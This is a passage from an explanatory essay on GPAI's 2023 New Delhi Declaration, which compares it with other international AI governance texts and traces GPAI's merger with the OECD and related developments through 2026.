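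At their briefing on 13 December, the ministers made the result sound closer to what Modi had asked for. PTI reported in Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) that members had pledged to create a global governance framework. Chandrasekhar said that GPAI would draw up broad principles and guardrails over the next few months and might hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that a task force or smaller group of members would do the drafting. The declaration does not mention the guardrails, the task force or the meeting.

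Readers could not easily check this at the time. PTI quoted passages from the declaration that evening, but Jain could not obtain the text, and Gateway House wrote on 21 December that the declaration was still not public.

### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

The ministers approved the declaration after a meeting of about four and a half hours, and all 29 members agreed to it. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the members reaffirm the OECD's principles and promise to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in their own jurisdictions. The same phrase is in the title of the US order and in the G7 leaders' statement of October. Members could keep the promise through regulations, policies, standards or other initiatives "as appropriate", so it did not require any of them to pass a law.

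Paragraph 6 sets out the risks that concerned the ministers:

- misinformation and disinformation
- unemployment
- a lack of transparency and fairness
- threats to intellectual property and personal data
- threats to human rights and democratic values

The risks listed in the ministers' declaration do not include catastrophic harm or loss of human control, although 17 of the countries present, and the EU, had acknowledged such dangers at Bletchley six weeks earlier. The list also omits cyberattacks and terrorism, which Modi had raised the day before. Members may have thought that other forums were better suited to these dangers, because GPAI's terms of reference excluded national defence and directed it towards practical projects. The omissions therefore do not show that the ministers had changed their minds.

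India's priorities fill the next three paragraphs. In paragraph 7 the ministers support India's intention to promote fairer access to "AI computing, high-quality diverse datasets, algorithms, software, testbeds" and other resources. This includes everything Bhatia had listed in October. The ministers support only an intention, through projects yet to be chosen, and promise no money or computers. Sharing would also have to respect intellectual property and data protection laws, which could rule out some of the most valuable datasets.

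Paragraph 8 is about helping countries, including poorer ones, build the skills, infrastructure and policies they need to use AI well. It is similar to the Bletchley Declaration's passage on capacity building and gives as little detail.

Paragraph 9 was a clearer success for India. It made sustainable agriculture a new theme for GPAI's work, including food production, drought, soil quality and the position of farm workers. It was India's role to propose the themes, and agriculture was an obvious choice for a country with so many farmers. In September, India had also secured a G20 commitment to promote digital technology for farmers. GPAI's experts planned their projects around the agreed themes, so this paragraph was likely to lead to actual work.

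The ministers also addressed the complaint that too few governments used GPAI's results. They committed to publicising GPAI's work and to adopting relevant projects in line with their own "contexts and priorities". They promised to seek more members from low- and middle-income countries and, according to PTI, gave Senegal a seat on the Steering Committee.

### GPAI's claim to have shaped the other texts

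In paragraph 12, the ministers "acknowledge GPAI's contribution" to the Bletchley Declaration, the September G20 declaration and the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima Process. The evidence for this contribution is stronger for some of these documents than for others.

The claim is strongest for the G7. GPAI was a partner in the ministers' meetings, and the G7 leaders had given it a role in completing the framework. This shows that GPAI was involved in the process, but not that any particular sentence or idea came from it.

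The evidence that GPAI influenced Bletchley comes from outside the declaration, in Britain's summary of the summit and Rishi Sunak's speech, which both mention GPAI. Bletchley's influence on New Delhi is easier to trace. According to the UK Government text, governments at Bletchley resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner" on trustworthy AI that "supports the good of all". The New Delhi ministers used both phrases in paragraph 12 of their declaration.

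The claim is weakest for the G20 declaration. Its section on AI does not mention GPAI and refers only to the G20's own AI principles of 2019, which predate GPAI. GPAI's members or experts may have offered advice in private. India was active in both groups, but it could have brought the same ideas to each without GPAI having contributed to the declaration.

### "Nodal" and "independent"

In paragraph 13, the ministers say they are "committed to positioning GPAI as a nodal initiative" with a key role in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance. In Indian official English, a nodal agency coordinates the work of others on a subject. The word therefore reflects India's ambition for GPAI, but the ministers wrote "a nodal initiative" rather than "the nodal initiative" and gave GPAI no new powers to coordinate others.

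They also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". The future of the OECD-hosted secretariat was still unsettled, so the word "independent" suggests that in December 2023 they did not want GPAI to be absorbed into a larger organisation. But they did want it to work more closely with the G20, G7, OECD, UNESCO and other UN bodies, and to avoid duplicating their efforts.

The declaration does not name the UN Advisory Body, the US order, the EU AI Act or the next AI safety summit. It mentions the G7 leaders' statement, but not the Code of Conduct issued with it. One might have expected an initiative that hoped to coordinate international work on AI to say how it would deal with these other efforts.

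### The five texts compared

The main differences between the texts are in their legal force and in what was supposed to happen next.

| Text | Legal force | Addressed to | Main risks named | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order | Binding, until revoked | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Deadlines for agencies; reports from companies |
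| Code of Conduct | Voluntary | Developers of advanced AI | Weapons, hacking, self-copying models, bias, disinformation | Proposals for monitoring |
| Bletchley Declaration | Not binding | Governments, with a special responsibility for frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control; also bias and privacy | More summits; a research network |
| EU AI Act deal | Binding once adopted | Mainly companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Threats to safety and fundamental rights; systemic risks | New AI Office, national authorities, fines |
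| New Delhi Declaration | Not binding | GPAI's members | Disinformation, unemployment, unfairness, threats to rights and data | Projects, with no deadlines |

The New Delhi Declaration places the fewest demands on companies. It has no equivalent of the Code's actions or of the special responsibility that the Bletchley signatories assigned to developers. It does have the most detailed passage on access to computing and data.

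### Did New Delhi balance safety with innovation?

A common reading is that the New Delhi ministers balanced innovation against risk, whereas Bletchley was about safety. Gateway House quoted an unnamed expert who saw this balance in the declaration. In *The GPAI New Delhi declaration attempts to find a balance*, the Indian exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi taught its students the contrast with Bletchley.

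This is partly true. The Bletchley signatories' agenda for further work was entirely about the risks of frontier AI, while the New Delhi ministers planned work on agriculture and access to resources. Chandrasekhar also encouraged the contrast, saying on 6 December that he was pleased safety and trust had dominated the talks at Bletchley, but that India did not want to see AI only in those terms.

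Both the Bletchley signatories and the New Delhi ministers wanted the benefits of AI and worried about its harms. The Bletchley signatories endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation, a term the New Delhi Declaration does not use, and opened with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security, clean energy and the climate. The New Delhi ministers listed more than half a dozen risks and committed themselves to safe AI.

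At Bletchley, governments concentrated on dangers that the most powerful models might create and on the science needed to understand them. In New Delhi, they concentrated on harms already familiar from existing AI and on the danger that poorer countries would lack the means to build their own. The EU and 17 countries approved both declarations, so these priorities were compatible, and India could support work on frontier risks in one forum while asking for computing power in another.

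### The UN interim report

The UN Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, later in December. The report proposed that international governance should include all countries, serve the public interest and be based on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also listed seven functions for international institutions, including regular scientific assessments of AI, risk monitoring and, most demanding of all, holding countries to agreed norms.

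One of the seven functions was international cooperation on talent, computing power and datasets, which overlaps heavily with paragraph 7 of the New Delhi Declaration. Another was to make different governance efforts work together, much as a "nodal" GPAI was meant to do. The Advisory Body did not yet recommend which institutions should perform them. It asked for comments first and planned to publish its final report in 2024, during India's year as Lead Chair of GPAI.

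## What became of the initiatives, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 GPAI's ministers merged it with the OECD's work on AI, seven months after promising to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". This settled the secretariat's future, which members had failed to agree on in 2023, and changed what India could expect from GPAI.

### The merger with the OECD

A working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. According to the plan GPAI's secretariat drafted, the group gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March. It then asked ministers to approve the details in writing by 28 June, with silence counting as consent. The ministers therefore probably had little left to decide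 when they met in New Delhi on 3 July.

Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in India's IT ministry, chaired that meeting, as Rediff Money's *GPAI Reaches Consensus on Future Vision* (2024) reported. In the declaration that GPAI (2024) published afterwards, the ministers recalled their earlier commitment to independence and announced an "integrated partnership with the OECD", but did not explain how the partnership was compatible with that commitment.

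The partnership had 44 member countries at its launch, according to OECD (2024). Six of GPAI's 28 countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The merger added 16 OECD members, of which 13 were European and the others were Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica.

The main terms were these:

- All members take part "on equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD.
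- A Plenary of all members meets at least twice a year and approves the work programme, publications and new members. Ministers meet separately in a Council, normally once a year.
- Decisions require consensus. Under GPAI's old rules, a two-thirds majority could overrule an objection.
- The OECD provides a single secretariat, and its rules of procedure apply, including those on budgets.
- Members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 before.
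- GPAI's experts and the OECD's form one community, with no limit on how long anyone can serve.
- The centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo continue, at their own governments' expense. Each has a seat on the Steering Group, which prepares decisions for the Plenary.

The official reasons for the merger were mostly practical. GPAI and the OECD both had networks of AI experts, their programmes were based on the same principles, and one secretariat would cost less than two. The OECD also expected the merger to bring research and policymaking closer together.

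Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) describes several problems with GPAI. The centres in Montréal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Governments found it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre, and uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes. Many experts had joined expecting to shape policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted GPAI only to supply practical tools.

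Independence would also have been expensive. The Brookings analysis estimates that a new international body would need at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. At €54,000 each, contributions from GPAI's 29 members would have given the secretariat about €1.6 million a year, although the host governments paid for the centres separately.

### What India gained and gave up

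India gained an equal say in the partnership's AI policy work without having to join the OECD. GPAI's old rules had steered it away from policy, but the new Plenary can approve policy reports, guidance and frameworks. India's dues fell by almost two-thirds, and GPAI planned to make Indian nationals eligible for jobs in the secretariat. At the request of one member, which it did not name, GPAI also added wording to the plan on equal footing and control of the budget, two matters in which India had an obvious interest.

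In return, India gave up the idea of an independent GPAI that would coordinate the work of others. The partnership approves its own budget, but only as part of an overall OECD budget that India has no role in adopting. India also had to share the leadership for the rest of 2024 with Slovakia, which chaired the OECD's working party on AI. No new expert centres were planned, so India would not get one like those in Canada, France and Japan.

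The July declaration was also weaker on shared computing and data, India's most specific request in 2023. Ministers promised to bridge digital divides but did not repeat the earlier paragraph on access to these resources. Still, the merger looks like a reasonable trade-off for India, because the alternative was a small organisation with an uncertain income.

### GPAI since the merger

GPAI's ministers next met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they confirmed GPAI as the official name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" and kept sustainable agriculture, the theme India had introduced, on the list of topics. They also credited India with making GPAI more visible, which Kavita Bhatia had wanted in October 2023.

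Consensus was harder to reach in Belgrade than it had been in July, when ministers reaffirmed UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI alongside the OECD's. Someone in Belgrade suggested citing UNESCO's Recommendation again, but members could not agree to it, according to the meeting record (GPAI, 2025). The record does not identify who objected.

The last declaration on GPAI's own list, *GPAI Declarations*, is from Belgrade. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that France, Serbia and Slovakia hosted a ministerial meeting in Paris. Slovakia then planned a summit and a "Bratislava Declaration" for November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists three main events in its account of that month's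 Bratislava AI Forum, none of them a GPAI Council.

The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs instead of a declaration. The summary lists projects including research on AI agents, a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside GPAI, and a study of AI in agriculture (GPAI, 2026). GPAI is also collecting live data on computing capacity, which could show which countries lack computing power but would not provide it.

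Malta and Saudi Arabia had just joined, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU. Both are high-income countries, although ministers had promised in 2023 and 2024 to seek members among poorer ones. The conditions for joining are also stricter. According to GPAI's page *About our work, partnerships and governance*, applicants must now adhere to the OECD's recommendation itself, whereas before the merger they could endorse a copy of its principles in GPAI's rulebook.

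### The US order, the AI Act, the Code and the UN

President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The United States remained in several of the voluntary initiatives, including GPAI.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its provider, as The Next Web reported that month. Neither GPAI nor the bodies behind the other international texts have comparable powers.

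The Code of Conduct gained a voluntary monitoring system. At the G7's request, the OECD developed a framework under which organisations publish reports on how they apply the Code. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and published 25 reports that year, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, added tick-box answers that make reports easier to compare, and organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. GPAI had seemed to lose its part in monitoring to the OECD in December 2023, but monitoring became one of GPAI's own projects after the merger.

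The UN's Advisory Body completed its final report in 2024. The General Assembly later created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes as a platform for governments and other interested groups. At the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called the UN the world's foremost platform for consensus, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). India had once wanted a similar role for GPAI.

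### The summits after Bletchley

The next summit in the Bletchley series took place in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records. Governments agreed a declaration there, but not the global framework that Rajeev Chandrasekhar had predicted. In February 2025, Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. India and China were among 58 countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security.

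India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed its declaration, according to the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Earlier counts were lower because some governments joined late. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsements for 21 February.

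| | GPAI declaration, December 2023 | AI Impact Summit declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 90 |
| African countries | 1 | 12 |
| China and Russia | Neither | Both |
| Computing and data | Support for India's intention to promote fairer access | "Take note" of a voluntary charter on access |
| Risks | Disinformation, unemployment, unfairness, threats to rights and data | No list; general passages on security and energy use |
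| GPAI's role | "A nodal initiative" | Not mentioned |

India therefore reached far more governments in 2026 than it had through GPAI. All of GPAI's 46 member countries except Argentina and Türkiye endorsed the declaration, as did 46 countries outside GPAI. The United States and Britain signed this time.

But the 2026 text is also weaker. To "take note" of a charter means acknowledging that it exists without promising to follow it. The declaration does not mention human rights, and its passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures". It also omits Modi's 2023 proposal for protocols on testing frontier AI, even though India was now the host, probably because a text that included it was unlikely to be acceptable to both the United States and China.

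### India's policy and the testing network

India has not joined the intergovernmental network for testing AI models. The network was founded in 2024 and took up work similar to what a smaller group had agreed on at Bletchley. UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Since Kenya is a member, a rule against developing countries cannot explain India's absence.

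At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and put the emphasis on measurement and evaluation. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the work. The network's discussions were due to continue at India's summit, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. In October 2026, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) still called for an Indian testing body and warned that otherwise other countries would define AI safety for the developing world.

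The Indian government has issued guidelines on AI governance, which Singh described in Geneva as promoting growth for everyone without stifling innovation, a position close to the government's in 2023. It has done more to expand computing power, and this work is more concrete than anything an international declaration had brought India. At the February summit it announced plans to add over 20,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, to the 38,000 already available through a public portal.

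India has also continued to work with rival groups of countries. In 2026, as president of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, it convened a forum of science academies on AI, according to New Kerala's *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026). In November, it joined nine other countries in a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

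### Whether the overlap does harm

Critics say that overlapping AI governance bodies duplicate work and let governments choose whichever forum demands least. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox that supports their case: there are hundreds of guides and frameworks, yet only a few states take part continuously in the most important work, which leaves many countries out.

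GPAI's members gave duplication as a reason for the merger with the OECD, which is good evidence that it existed. The history of India's request for computing power is more troubling. GPAI's ministers supported the idea in 2023, the UN Advisory Body listed it among its proposed functions that same month, and governments took note of a charter on it in 2026, but none of these texts commits anyone to provide computing power.

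The evidence that states choose the weakest forum is less clear. The United States and Britain rejected the Paris statement and then endorsed the New Delhi one, which committed them to very little. That fits the critics' argument, although Britain had complained that the Paris text was too weak. Neither text was binding, so neither government escaped a legal duty by choosing between them. Nor can companies avoid the EU AI Act through their governments' choice of forum, because it applies to the models they supply in the EU.

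Other scholars see the same institutions as a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the rest. The Brookings analysis makes a strong case for this arrangement, arguing that small groups of like-minded countries can act quickly and larger groups can then build on the results, as the G20 did when it based its AI principles on the OECD's. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also prefer a network to a single central body because they think only a network can keep up with AI.

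The G7 wrote the Code of Conduct, the OECD built its reporting system, and GPAI now helps to improve that system. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes a study by the French centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the system concern matters that the EU's rules also cover. Companies can therefore save work by reusing evidence they have prepared for the EU. Reporting is voluntary, however, and companies that take part still have to file a separate report.

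On this record, the division of labour has worked best on rules and reporting for AI developers, where the G7, the OECD and the EU share many members and principles. It has worked worst on access to computing, which costs money and which no institution has taken responsibility for providing to the poorer countries that want it.

To address that gap, Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced plans in July 2025 for a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries that lack AI capacity. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare the proposal with 14 other institutions and agreements. They classify GPAI as a body that admits countries with shared values, whereas the Chinese organisation would be open to any sovereign state. They see the plan as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states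 build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. The organisation was still mostly a plan in June 2026. It scored one on their five-point scale for features such as a charter, a secretariat and a budget, while GPAI scored four.
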